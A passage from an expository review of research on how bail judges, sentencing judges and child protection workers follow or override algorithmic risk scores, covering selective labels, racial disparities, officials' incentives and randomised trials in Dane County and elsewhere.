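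The influential paper *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared bail judges with an algorithm. It found that letting the algorithm decide could cut the jail population by 42% with no change in crime, according to Albright's summary in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025). But the judges decided without a score, so the comparison doesn't show whether judges who see a score and can override it do better or worse than the algorithm alone.

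### A city where judges saw the score

The working paper *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined that question using the records of 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The final version, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, has the same main findings.

The records cover 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. For each case the judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of a missed court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. Both came from adding up points for facts such as the defendant's earlier convictions and age at first arrest. The recommendation was to detain defendants who scored 6 for new arrests, about 16% of cases, and to release everyone else, often with regular check-ins.

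Judges could override the recommendation for any reason. They detained 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54% of those whom it recommended detaining. The recommendation still influenced them, since release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where it changed from release to detention.

The report also contained facts that the score didn't use, such as the details of the charge, whether the defendant was homeless, and any warnings from the court's pretrial staff. Judges usually decided from this report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, with the defendant on a video link from jail. In this court, the sister who promised to drive her brother to his hearing would probably have spoken too late to affect the decision. The study therefore tests how judges use written facts that the score leaves out, and provides little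 evidence about what they might learn by meeting the defendant.

### Estimating what detained defendants would have done

Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that strictness wouldn't be mistaken for skill. For a judge who released 80% of her defendants, they estimated what would have happened if she had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

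In an invented example, a judge sees 100 defendants and releases 80. The algorithm alone would also release 80, but not all the same people.

| Defendant's score | Judge's decision | Defendants | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the 80 lowest | Release | 68 | 9 |
| Among the 80 lowest | Detain | 12 | Unknown |
| Among the 20 highest | Release | 12 | 4 |
| Among the 20 highest | Detain | 8 | Unknown |

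The judge's misconduct rate is 13 in 80, or 16.25%. The algorithm's rate depends on the 12 people in the second row, whom the judge detained but the algorithm would have released. (The eight people in the last row don't affect either rate, because both would detain them.) If none of the 12 would have committed misconduct, the algorithm's rate is 11%, and if all of them would have, it is 26%. This uncertainty is called the selective labels problem, and it is just as bad in the real data. When Angelova and colleagues assumed first that no detained defendant would have committed misconduct, and then that all of them would have, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%.

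They got a much narrower answer by looking at other judges. The court's judges rotate through shifts, so two judges who work the same kind of shift see similar defendants, almost as if assigned at random. Suppose that judges who release 80% of the low-score defendants see misconduct in 12.75% of those releases, and that judges who release 90% see it in 13.25%. The misconduct rate rises by half a percentage point for every ten-point rise in the release rate, so a judge who released all of them should see 13.75%, or 11 in 80. Nine of those 11 are already in the table, which leaves about 2 among the 12 people whom the first judge detained. By overriding the score, she jailed 12 people, about 2 of whom would have committed misconduct, and released 12 others, 4 of whom did.

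Angelova and colleagues fitted a line like this for each score cutoff and read off its value at 100% release. This takes little extrapolation for low cutoffs, because many judges release nearly everyone with a low score. The estimated misconduct rate was 13.8% for the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing and 14.7% for all defendants. The researchers then joined the estimates for the different cutoffs, compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's release rate, and adjusted for chance, which can make a judge with few cases look better or worse than she is.

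### Nine judges in ten did worse

Misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm alone at the same release rates. That is 15% of the average misconduct rate, or about 300 offences a year. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, with a standard error of 6 points, so the true share could be below 80%. A more sophisticated algorithm built from the same facts would have outperformed 95% of them.

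The differences between judges don't seem to be luck. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. When a judge's earlier cases predicted one point more misconduct than under the algorithm, her later cases had about 0.7 points more, on average.

By this estimate, nearly 70% of the judges also released slightly riskier people than if they had picked the same number at random, even though they had a useful score and a detailed report.

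This result is harder to believe. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct. If the rate for all defendants would have been 14.7%, then the rate among those whom the judges detained would have been only about 9%. Judges would have to be jailing people who were much safer than the people they released, even though they were also more likely to jail defendants with high scores. When the researchers fitted a curve instead of a straight line, they got 13.5% for all defendants, and that would put the rate among the detained at about 2%. (The 15.9% isn't adjusted for differences between shifts, as the other figures are, so this arithmetic is only approximate.)

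A small error in the extrapolation is a likely reason. So few defendants are detained that raising the estimate for all defendants by one standard error, or one percentage point, would raise the implied rate among the detained from 9% to about 15%. The share of judges who did worse than the lottery is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 42% to 97%.

The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is better supported. If all the extrapolated rates were one point too low, the average gap would shrink from 2.4 points to 1.4, but the algorithm would still do better. Angelova and colleagues also extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge at each cutoff, then assumed the best and the worst about the few remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

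The algorithm that outperformed the judges was only modestly better than the lottery. At the 84.5% release rate its recommendations implied, following it would have led to about one fewer case of misconduct per 100 releases than the lottery.

### What the better judges did differently

To find out how the judges differed, Angelova and colleagues divided them into high-skill and low-skill groups. The high-skill group included every judge whose estimated chance of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so some of them probably did do worse. On average, misconduct rates were 1.5 points lower than the algorithm's for high-skill judges and 3.5 points higher for low-skill judges.

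The high-skill and low-skill judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and at similar scores. They also treated the facts behind the score in much the same way. For example, both groups were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release someone on probation or parole than the score alone would suggest. When the researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions from those facts, the two sets of predicted decisions led to almost the same misconduct rate. The high-skill judges' actual decisions were better than the predicted ones, and the low-skill judges' were worse. The difference between the groups therefore probably came from something outside the score.

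Some of the low-skill judges' mistakes came from misjudging facts in the report. They were much less willing than high-skill judges to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although these facts are weak predictors of misconduct. They were more willing to release people with a warning from pretrial staff or a charge of violence against an adult, which do predict it. (The working paper states how predictive these facts are without giving the figures.) But a model using both the score's inputs and the report's other facts accounts for only about 1 of the low-skill judges' 3.5 extra points of misconduct. Most of the rest comes from inconsistency between cases, as with the judge in the earlier example who kept changing how much weight she gave her own impression.

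Money bail may be one source of that inconsistency. A judge who sets bail at $5,000 typically requires a 10% deposit, so the defendant goes home only if someone can find $500. The report contains nothing about his finances, so the judge has to guess what he can pay, and a wrong guess can jail a harmless defendant or release a dangerous one. At the same scores, low-skill judges were about 10 percentage points more likely to require money, and they did particularly badly in those cases. High-skill judges more often ordered supervision, treatment for drugs or alcohol, or no contact with the victim.

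These conditions complicate the claim that high-skill judges predict better. If supervision or treatment prevents misconduct, a judge who orders it will have a lower misconduct rate even if she is no better at choosing whom to release. Some of the best judges' advantage would then come from the conditions they ordered, which an algorithm that only chooses between release and detention can't order. Angelova and colleagues cite evidence that money bail doesn't change how released defendants behave, but that doesn't show whether supervision or treatment does.

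Judges also reacted to crimes that had nothing to do with the defendant before them. After hearing the case of a person arrested for a homicide or another serious violent felony while on pretrial release, judges released other defendants 5.4 percentage points less often over the next four shifts, then went back to normal. The judge had usually not been the one who released that person. For low-skill judges, the largest drop was about 12 points, according to a graph in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). Release rates fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white defendants, and most of the extra detentions were of people whom the algorithm recommended releasing.

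Angelova and colleagues regard this as an overreaction to a vivid event. If the judges had learned something real about risk, misconduct among the people they still released should have fallen, and the effect shouldn't have faded within days. Misconduct among those released barely changed, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a useful change. Low-skill judges cut releases by 5.6 points and high-skill judges raised them by 0.2, but each figure has a standard error of 2.2, so the difference between the groups just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

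The researchers also surveyed 28 of the judges about what they consider when deciding whether to demand money. High-skill judges said they gave less weight to race and more to mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances. These answers were consistent with their decisions, but the sample is small, and judges may not report accurately how much race matters to them.

A court that wanted to let only its skilled judges override the score would struggle to identify them in advance. Experience, sex, race, political party, a law degree and a past as a prosecutor didn't predict skill. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but this could be chance, given how many characteristics were tested. Even the judges' own records were mostly too noisy to show reliably which individuals were skilled.

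### Do judges want what the law wants?

All these comparisons assume that judges try to minimise misconduct. If a judge knowingly releases a riskier defendant because he has small children, she looks like a poor predictor even though she has another aim.

Angelova and colleagues tested several versions of this objection. The results were similar for missed court dates, new arrests and violent arrests taken separately, which suggests that judges didn't do worse just because they cared more about violent crime than missed court dates. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The low-skill judges didn't seem to be giving up accuracy for racial fairness either. About a third of judges had smaller racial gaps in release than the algorithm among defendants of equal risk, but these tended to be the more accurate judges.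 The researchers also compared defendants within groups defined by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge, in case judges favoured some kinds of people. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

These checks make the most obvious alternative aims unlikely, but they can't rule out that judges sometimes override the score out of mercy, for reasons that vary from case to case, such as a sick parent or a new job. Under the law such an override is still a mistake, even though the judge didn't misjudge the risk.

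The checks also don't account for judges' own interests. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) describes judges who cited scores selectively in pretrial hearings to justify punitive decisions while dealing with heavy caseloads, legal duties and public scrutiny. A judge may be named in the newspaper if someone she releases kills a stranger, while a needless detention stays hidden. Albright suggests that this could also explain the reaction to violent crimes, because leniency becomes riskier for the judge when a serious case draws public attention, even if the next defendant is no more dangerous.

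### A new recommendation with the same score

A change in Kentucky law let Albright study these incentives separately from beliefs. Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976 (McKay 2025, *Who decides?*). Under the version that took effect in March 2011, a pending case added 7 points, a prior misdemeanour conviction added 2, and the total could reach 24. A court officer could tell the judge by phone whether the total was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more).

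In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges not require money bail from defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for those at high risk and didn't change how officers calculated the score. Judges who already knew the risk level therefore learned nothing about any defendant from the law. If they cared only about risk, their decisions should have stayed the same.

The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail, initially 31%, rose by 15 percentage points relative to the trend for high-risk defendants. However, the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some judges may have been hearing it for the first time.

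Albright separated the effect of the risk level from that of the recommendation by looking at the border between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation doesn't. The jump in leniency there was nearly as large before the law as after it, so she estimates that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases. Once she allowed for the other 20%, she found that the recommendation itself had raised the chance of avoiding money bail by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points for defendants just below the border between moderate and high risk. That is an increase of 30% to 40% over the comparable rate without a recommendation, which was 16%. The recommendation also made judges more lenient towards people facing minor charges who had no risk factors, even though their low risk was obvious without a score.

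Albright's explanation is that the recommendation let judges share the blame for a bad release with the legislature. The earlier formula for the cutoff, *a*/(*a* + *b*), shows how this could work if *a* and *b* are harms to the judge herself. If the recommendation halves her blame for a bad release, a cutoff of 30% rises to 46%. She would then release the man with a 40% score, whom she would have jailed before, even though her view of his risk hasn't changed.

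The results fit this explanation but don't prove it. Judges may have felt a duty to follow the legislature's wishes, or found it easier to follow the recommendation than to give a reason for departing from it, although a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) show in theory that people follow recommendations too closely when departing from one feels like a loss or invites an audit. They suggest that an algorithm could improve decisions by sometimes withholding its recommendation. Albright didn't measure misconduct, so her study can't show whether Kentucky's judges became more accurate.

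Kentucky's reform also may not have sent many more people home. A brief published by the American Constitution Society (2018) found that the reform had little or no effect on incarceration, and that judges differed greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations. Judges could have demanded money less often without jailing fewer people, because some defendants would have paid the bail and gone home anyway.

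Elections can make judges less likely to override the score. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, compared 17 bail judges who faced reelection in 2017 with 38 who didn't. Just before the vote, the judges up for reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but they went back to their old habits soon afterwards. This is probably because releasing someone against the algorithm's advice is hardest to defend during a campaign, since nothing suggests that the judges changed their minds about the score for only a few months.

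Misconduct changed little during the campaign, and the researchers conclude that this kind of public scrutiny won't make judges use algorithms more effectively. But the study may have been too small to detect an improvement. Angelova and colleagues report that the algorithm recommended detention in only 20% of the cases. If judges had lowered their release rate for those defendants by 10 percentage points, they would have jailed only 2 more of every 100 defendants overall, and most of the additional people jailed would probably not have committed misconduct if released.

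## Departures from scores in sentencing, supervision and child protection

Bail law gives judges a narrow aim, so researchers can treat a release that raises misconduct as a mistake. Other officials have more to consider. A judge passing sentence also has to decide what the offender deserves, and a child protection worker must consider whether a child is safe tonight as well as whether she will be safe in two years. When these officials override a score, they may have misjudged the risk, had another aim, or corrected an error in the score, and the record of the decision often doesn't show which.

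### Virginia's recommendations for low-risk offenders

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent offenders. To free some prison beds, it aimed to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison, and it planned to use a risk score to choose them. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) evaluated the results. The detailed figures below come from the 2019 working paper of the same title and may differ a little from the published ones.

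Courts across the state began using the score in July 2002. It adds up points for facts such as age, sex, employment, marital status and criminal record, and predicts whether a person will be convicted of another felony within three years of returning to the community. It covers people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences who have no violent convictions and for whom the state's sentencing guidelines recommend jail or prison.

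If a defendant scored below a cutoff meant to pick out the safest quarter, a ticked box on the judge's cover sheet recommended an alternative punishment. The alternative to prison was probation or a shorter jail term, and the alternative to jail was no time in custody. A judge could ignore the recommendation without giving a reason, because both the usual sentence and the alternative complied with the guidelines.

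Stevenson and Doleac first checked whether judges paid attention to the recommendation for an alternative punishment. Defendants with scores just above and just below the cutoff are nearly alike, but only those below it get the recommendation, so a jump in sentences at the cutoff probably comes from the recommendation. Defendants just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges gave an alternative punishment to fewer than half of the defendants recommended for one.

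To estimate the overall effect, the researchers compared how sentencing changed after the score was introduced for defendants who were eligible for it and for those who weren't. For example, if the share sent to jail or prison had fallen from 80% to 75% among eligible defendants and from 70% to 68% among the others, the estimated effect would be a fall of 3 percentage points, because the other 2 points would probably have happened anyway. The actual estimated effect on incarceration was close to zero and fairly precise. Judges had given shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores, and the changes cancelled out.

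If the score had helped judges imprison higher-risk people and release lower-risk ones, crime should have fallen even if the number in custody stayed the same. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did. They counted new felony convictions within three years of sentencing, so their count would be lower if prison had prevented crimes by confining people. Judges also seemed to use the score less over time, which suggests they didn't find it very helpful.

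Incarceration reduced reconvictions for up to seven years after sentencing. The data therefore didn't support one possible explanation, that prison offset the crimes it prevented by making the high-risk defendants more likely to offend later.

Another possible explanation is that the score was too weak to help. Even a model that the researchers built explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended, but this figure is usually low for uncommon yes-or-no events. If a quarter of defendants had a 6% chance of reconviction and the rest had a 17% chance, a score that separated the two groups perfectly would explain only about 2% of the variation, even though one group would be nearly three times as likely to be reconvicted as the other. Virginia's score did sort many defendants by risk, but it is unclear how much of this the judges already knew.

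### Leniency towards young defendants

Judges also had a reason to depart from the scores of young defendants. Age is one of the best predictors of crime, so these defendants tended to have high scores. But courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they consider young people less to blame for what they do.

Relative to older defendants, those under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison after courts introduced the score, and their sentences grew by 12%. Stevenson and Doleac estimated by simulation that these increases would have been 15 points and 53% if judges had followed every recommendation. Judges therefore spared young defendants most of the extra punishment by using their discretion.

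A judge can do this without misjudging anyone's risk, as the cutoff formula from the bail example, *a*/(*a* + *b*), shows. If she considers a new crime four times as bad as a needless prison term for a 40-year-old, her cutoff for him is 20%. If she thinks a needless term does twice as much harm to a 20-year-old, her cutoff for him is 33%. If both defendants have a 25% risk, she will send the 40-year-old to prison and release the 20-year-old.

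In the published version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac report that if judges had strictly followed the recommendations, incarceration would have fallen overall but young people would have received longer sentences. Data about reoffending can't show whether that would have been a good tradeoff, because the answer depends on how much less a 20-year-old deserves to be punished than an older offender.

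However, a systematic pattern of overrides may not reflect an acceptable aim. Statewide, the researchers found no evidence that the score had widened the racial gap in sentences, though they couldn't rule out a moderate increase. The gap did widen in the courts where judges responded to the score most. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores, but judges were also more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. Unlike leniency for the young, this difference follows no established principle of sentencing.

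Virginia also had a separate score for sex offenders. Its rules allowed judges to give longer sentences when the score was high and changed nothing when it was low, yet sentences for rape became shorter on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover for leniency. This is a guess, based partly on interviews in which judges said that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for them than imprisoning someone who wouldn't have. Albright gives a similar explanation for how Kentucky's bail judges responded to a recommendation.

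Prosecutors also influence these decisions. Most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, and prosecutors can see the score while they negotiate, so some of the leniency towards young defendants may have come from them.

### How a child protection hotline works

Child protection agencies receive far more reports than they can usefully investigate. When a teacher, doctor or relative calls a hotline worried about a child, the agency has to decide whether to screen the report in, which means opening an investigation, or screen it out. Needless investigations frighten families and take up workers' time, but a child may be seriously hurt if the agency screens out a report it should have investigated.

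*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes how Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, handles reports of child abuse and neglect. State law requires an investigation of every report that alleges abuse. Most reports allege neglect, and for these a call screener gathers the facts and recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor reviews the recommendation. If they decide to investigate, an investigator visits the home, and in the most serious cases a court removes the child. The screeners don't hear what happened to the families afterwards, so they have little opportunity to learn from their mistakes.

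Screeners could already look up a family's history in the county's records, including earlier reports, arrests and time in jail, but they had little guidance on how to use it. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses these records into a score from 1 to 20. The first version predicted two risks for each child: that a court would remove the child from home within two years if the agency screened the report in, and that someone would report the child again within two years if the agency screened it out. Workers saw only the highest score for any child in the report. A later version predicted only removals.

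If a child's removal score was 18 or more, the tool labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in", but a supervisor could still screen it out after documenting a reason. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that supervisors did this for 21% of the children with that label.

Workers know what the caller has alleged, which the score leaves out. One told Cheng and colleagues that the tool does not take the allegation into account, even if the caller says that the father has killed the mother in front of the children. The score therefore summarises the family's past, and the worker has to combine it with the caller's report. This private information gives workers a better chance of complementarity than participants in most laboratory experiments had. But because workers can also read the family's records,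 they may count the same history twice.

### When workers saw the wrong score

For more than a year after the tool's introduction, a technical fault gave workers wrong scores for some families. Database queries returned zeros instead of facts about the family, so a parent with a criminal record could appear to have none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores workers should have seen and compared them with the scores they did see.

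Workers were less likely to follow a score's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Their decisions had changed noticeably after the county introduced the tool, so they were not simply ignoring it.

The researchers interpret the result as a warning against full automation, because an agency that acted on the scores alone would have followed the wrong ones too. But workers could have produced this pattern without noticing that anything was wrong with the scores. Suppose a worker never looks at the score and relies only on the call and the case file. She screens in 80% of families whose correct score is high and 40% of those whose correct score is low. If the fault gives a high-risk family a low score, she will still screen in that family 80% of the time. She therefore departs from wrongly low scores twice as often as from correctly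 low ones.

A worker's independent judgement still protects families from faulty data, whether or not she spots the fault. But her overrides of correctly calculated scores may not be improvements, because she can easily do better than a score that is missing part of a family's history and still do worse than one that includes all of it. Most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, so the study provides less evidence about how workers respond to large errors.

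### What workers changed in Allegheny County

Cheng and colleagues compared the workers' decisions with those of the algorithm alone. They assumed that the algorithm alone would screen in every child with a score of 15 or more, the tool's high-risk range. They used the corrected scores and left out reports for which workers had no choice.

| Share of children screened in | Black children | White children | Gap |
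|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the score, 2015–16 | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
| Workers with the score, 2016–18 | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 points |
| Algorithm alone, 2016–18 | 71.0% | 50.9% | 20.0 points |

The workers' overrides more than halved the racial gap that the algorithm alone would have produced. The size of the difference depends on the cutoff, and a cutoff of 15 gives one of the largest gaps, but the workers' gap was smaller than the algorithm's at every cutoff from 10 to 20.

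To understand why, the researchers watched and interviewed 13 workers and supervisors in 2021. Many thought the score was too high for families with long histories in public systems and too low for families who had stayed out of them. A family that pays for private therapy leaves fewer traces in county records than one that uses public services. Because Black families in the county are more often poor and more often in these records, correcting the scores for this difference would narrow the racial gap even if the worker never considered race. Some workers said they didn't consider race, while others said they allowed for the possibility that people report Black families too readily.

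These explanations are plausible, but the interviews took place about three years after the decisions in the data, when the county was using a newer version of the tool. The researchers had also shown the workers statistics about the racial gap before asking them about it.

A smaller gap is an improvement only if differences in danger to the children didn't justify the larger one. Cheng and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy. They counted a decision to screen in as right if a court removed the child within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and a decision to screen out as right if neither happened. By that measure the workers were right for 46.5% of the children, and the algorithm alone would have been right for 51.0%.

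Before the tool was introduced, the workers' accuracy was 49.7% and the algorithm's was 55.2%. This gap narrowed by about one percentage point after the workers began to see the score. That is compatible with a small benefit, but the algorithm's own accuracy fell by four points, so the cases had changed too.

These figures also have a problem with selective labels. Screening a child out probably made a removal less likely and another report more likely, so the workers' decision affected the outcome that the researchers used to judge it. Following the algorithm alone would also have led to more children being investigated, 62% compared with 58% under the workers, which may explain part of the difference in accuracy.

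### Fewer errors after the score arrived

Rittenhouse and colleagues instead asked whether workers with the score did better than workers without it. They compared reports of neglect from before and after the tool was introduced in August 2016. The racial gap in screening had been about 11 percentage points, and it fell by 3.3 points. Most of the change was among reports with the highest scores, where the gap fell by about two thirds.

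This result is compatible with the finding that the algorithm alone would have widened the gap. Suppose workers without a score screen in 80% of high-scoring Black children and 70% of high-scoring white children. If a mandatory label raises both figures to 90%, the gap among high-scoring children disappears. A rule that followed the score for every child could still widen the overall gap, because a larger share of Black children have high scores.

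To check whether the smaller gap had left children worse off, the researchers counted both kinds of error. They counted a report as a false negative if the agency screened it out and a child from the family was in foster care within six months. False negatives fell by 22% for reports about white children and by 11% for reports about Black children. False positives, meaning investigations that confirmed no allegation, fell by 18% in both groups.

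An agency that becomes stricter will usually reduce one kind of error and increase the other, so a fall in both suggests that workers were choosing better, which is augmentation. A general decline in removals would also have reduced false negatives, but it can't explain the whole result. When the researchers counted an investigation as a false positive if no child entered foster care within six months, false positives fell by 4%, whereas a decline in removals would have increased them.

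This is still a comparison of two periods, and other things may have changed between them. The researchers checked the trend in false positives using abuse reports, which the agency always investigates, and found that it was upward. They had no such check for false negatives. An earlier evaluation that the county commissioned was less favourable. Cheng and colleagues summarise it as finding that the tool made workers more accurate about the children they screened in but may have made them slightly less accurate about those they screened out. Vaithianathan, one of the three researchers on the newer study, was also one of the tool's designers.

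None of these results shows whether Allegheny's workers kept children safer than the score alone would have. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared workers with workers. Cheng and colleagues compared workers with an algorithm, but on outcomes the workers didn't consider very important.

### A county with the score only in the morning

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied another county, in the western United States, using records from 2020 to 2023. A supervisor and up to three caseworkers there meet for an hour to discuss as many as four reports. From December 2021, the supervisor could consult a similar score, which predicted whether a court would remove the child within two years. Because of a technical limitation, the county's computer system could display the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones.

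This sounds close to a randomised experiment, because nobody chose which teams would see the score based on how dangerous the reports were. Haim and Vaithianathan found only small effects, mainly that teams with the score screened in fewer low-risk families and sent more of those they did screen in to an informal assessment instead of a formal investigation. Decisions about high-risk families changed little, and the effects faded over time even as supervisors consulted the score more often.

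The evidence for these effects is weak. The January 2026 draft describes a comparison of morning and afternoon meetings before and after the score was introduced, but later states that unreliable timestamps made this impossible. It also reports the effect on low-risk families as a decrease in some passages and an increase in others. Morning teams screened in 48% of children and afternoon teams 37%, although the average risk score was the same. Without reliable timestamps from before the score was introduced, nobody can tell whether that difference already existed.

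The fading may have an innocent explanation, since workers might have learned from the score and begun to apply those lessons without it, including in the afternoon. Or they might have kept opening the page with the score but stopped caring about it. Such fading isn't universal. The radiologists with the blood-clot program came to accept more of its findings.

Haim and Vaithianathan also found that the score predicted removals better than the teams' decisions, which hardly predicted them at all. This looks worse for the teams because a removal normally follows an investigation, so one would expect more removals among the children they screened in, even if they had chosen badly. But an investigation can also bring a family help that makes a removal unnecessary, and the teams may not have been trying to predict removals.

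### Telling another aim from a mistake

Allegheny's workers told Cheng and colleagues that they were looking for signs of immediate danger, such as a home with no food or a parent too drunk to look after a baby. They didn't think a child's removal from home within two years was a good measure of whether a report deserved a visit. Courts sometimes place teenagers in foster care because of conflict with their parents rather than abuse, and many neglected children never go into care. The workers also doubted that repeat reports were a good measure, since some come from divorced parents who report each other out of spite.

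Suppose a neighbour reports that a toddler hasn't eaten since yesterday. The agency has never dealt with the family, so the family's score is low. A worker overrides the score, an investigator finds no food in the kitchen, and the agency arranges food and child care. Because the child then stays at home and nobody calls again, this override would count as an error in most of the studies above. Cheng and colleagues write that such comparisons may judge workers at "a game that they are not playing".

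This is a serious objection to the claim that workers do worse than the score. But it can't justify every override, because then no record could ever show that an official had made a mistake. Haim and Vaithianathan reply that risk is the main legal standard for screening, and that a team with 15 minutes for each report can't weigh many subtle considerations. They accept that workers should depart from the score when the call contains something new and important. When it doesn't, they think ignoring the score makes decisions worse.

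One way to test the objection is to compare decisions within a group that an official might want to treat differently, such as young defendants. A judge who wants to be lenient to them has a reason to release more of them than the score recommends, but not to release the more dangerous of two and jail the safer one. In the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, most judges still did worse than the algorithm among defendants of similar age. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that earlier research exaggerated judges' errors by overlooking their reluctance to jail the young. That may be right for sentencing, but it doesn't seem to explain the results from that bail court.

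Researchers can also measure the outcomes officials care about, such as injuries to children. Cheng and colleagues cite evidence that children with higher scores on the newer Allegheny tool more often went to hospital with injuries. The score therefore predicts both harm to children and the agency's own later decisions. This answers part of the workers' complaint, but comparing their decisions with the score would require knowing whether the children they chose to investigate were in more danger than those who would have been investigated on the score alone. A randomised trial in child protection has used hospital records of injuries to test whether showing workers a score keeps children safer.

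A third kind of evidence comes from giving officials new information while leaving their aims alone. In Allegheny County, the fall in false positives came from low- and medium-risk reports, where workers mostly had no default to follow. If they had been investigating those families for reasons unrelated to long-term risk, learning that the risk was low would have given them little reason to stop. The fact that they investigated fewer of them suggests that some of the earlier investigations were mistakes by the workers' own standards. (They may also have felt that the county expected them to agree with the tool.)

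Probation supervision raises a further difficulty, because an officer's override can change the outcome. Many probation services use a score to decide how closely to watch someone, and an officer may raise the level for a man with a low score because any new offence would be very serious. If he commits no new offence, the override looks like a mistake, although the extra supervision may have prevented one. Closer supervision can also make the override look justified merely because an officer who visits every week will discover more violations than one who visits every few months. Comparing how well risk levels predict reoffending before and after officers adjust them can't by itself separate these effects from the officers' skill.

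It would help if officials recorded their predictions separately from their decisions. Allegheny's supervisors already have to document why they override a mandatory screen-in, but a reason alone doesn't show whether they agree with the score about the risk. Cheng and colleagues watched a caseworker handle a report about a child who had the highest possible score, 20, and was already in custody. The caseworker had expected a high score but wanted to screen the report out because an investigation would have achieved nothing. If another worker had screened out the same report because she thought the family was safe, the county's data would show the same override. A written estimate of the risk would distinguish the two cases.

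## Randomised field trials in a court and in child protection

Studies based on court and hotline records have to estimate what officials would have decided without a score. A randomised field trial measures this directly, because real cases are randomly assigned to come with or without a score, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. Few such trials exist, and they provide the strongest evidence against the pattern of people with a score deciding worse than the algorithm alone. But in the two trials with the most detailed comparisons, the algorithm never decided a case alone, so its results still have to be estimated.

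### One judge in Dane County

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge sees people soon after their arrest and sets either a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or cash bail, which does. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial in which the judge received a score called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in a random half of the cases. The PSA uses age and criminal history to rate the risks of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. A fixed formula then turns these ratings into a recommendation for a signature bond or cash bail.

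The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests. Without the PSA, the judge's decisions differed from its recommendations in slightly more than 30% of cases. Seeing the recommendations reduced this disagreement by 5.6 percentage points but didn't make the judge more accurate.

Accuracy is hard to measure here because of selective labels, since nobody knows whether a person who had to post cash bail would have reoffended on a signature bond. Randomisation solves this problem for the comparison between the judge with and without the PSA, because both groups should contain the same share of people who would not reoffend on a signature bond. If the judge gives signature bonds to 60 such people per 100 cases without the PSA and 62 with it, then two fewer people per 100 cases must have received needless cash bail with the PSA, even though they can't be identified.

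The researchers found no statistically significant change in the judge's overall error rate, in needless cash bail or in signature bonds followed by a new crime. The estimates were fairly precise, so the trial provides some evidence against a large benefit. (Cash bail counts as correct here if the person would have reoffended on a signature bond, even if he pays the deposit, goes home and reoffends anyway.)

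### Bounding the algorithm's errors

The researchers knew what the PSA recommended in every case, including those in which the judge didn't see it. That was enough to calculate a range for how the PSA alone would have done. An invented example shows the method, using 100 cases that the judge decides without the PSA:

| PSA recommends | Judge chooses | Cases | Would reoffend on a signature bond |
|---|---|---|---|
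| Signature bond | Signature bond | 65 | 13 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 10 | Unknown |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 18 | 6 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 7 | Unknown |

Where the judge and the PSA agree, they make the same errors, so those cases don't affect the comparison. The judge gave signature bonds to 18 people for whom the PSA did not recommend them, and 6 of these decisions were false negatives. Following the PSA would have avoided those 6 errors but produced 12 false positives.

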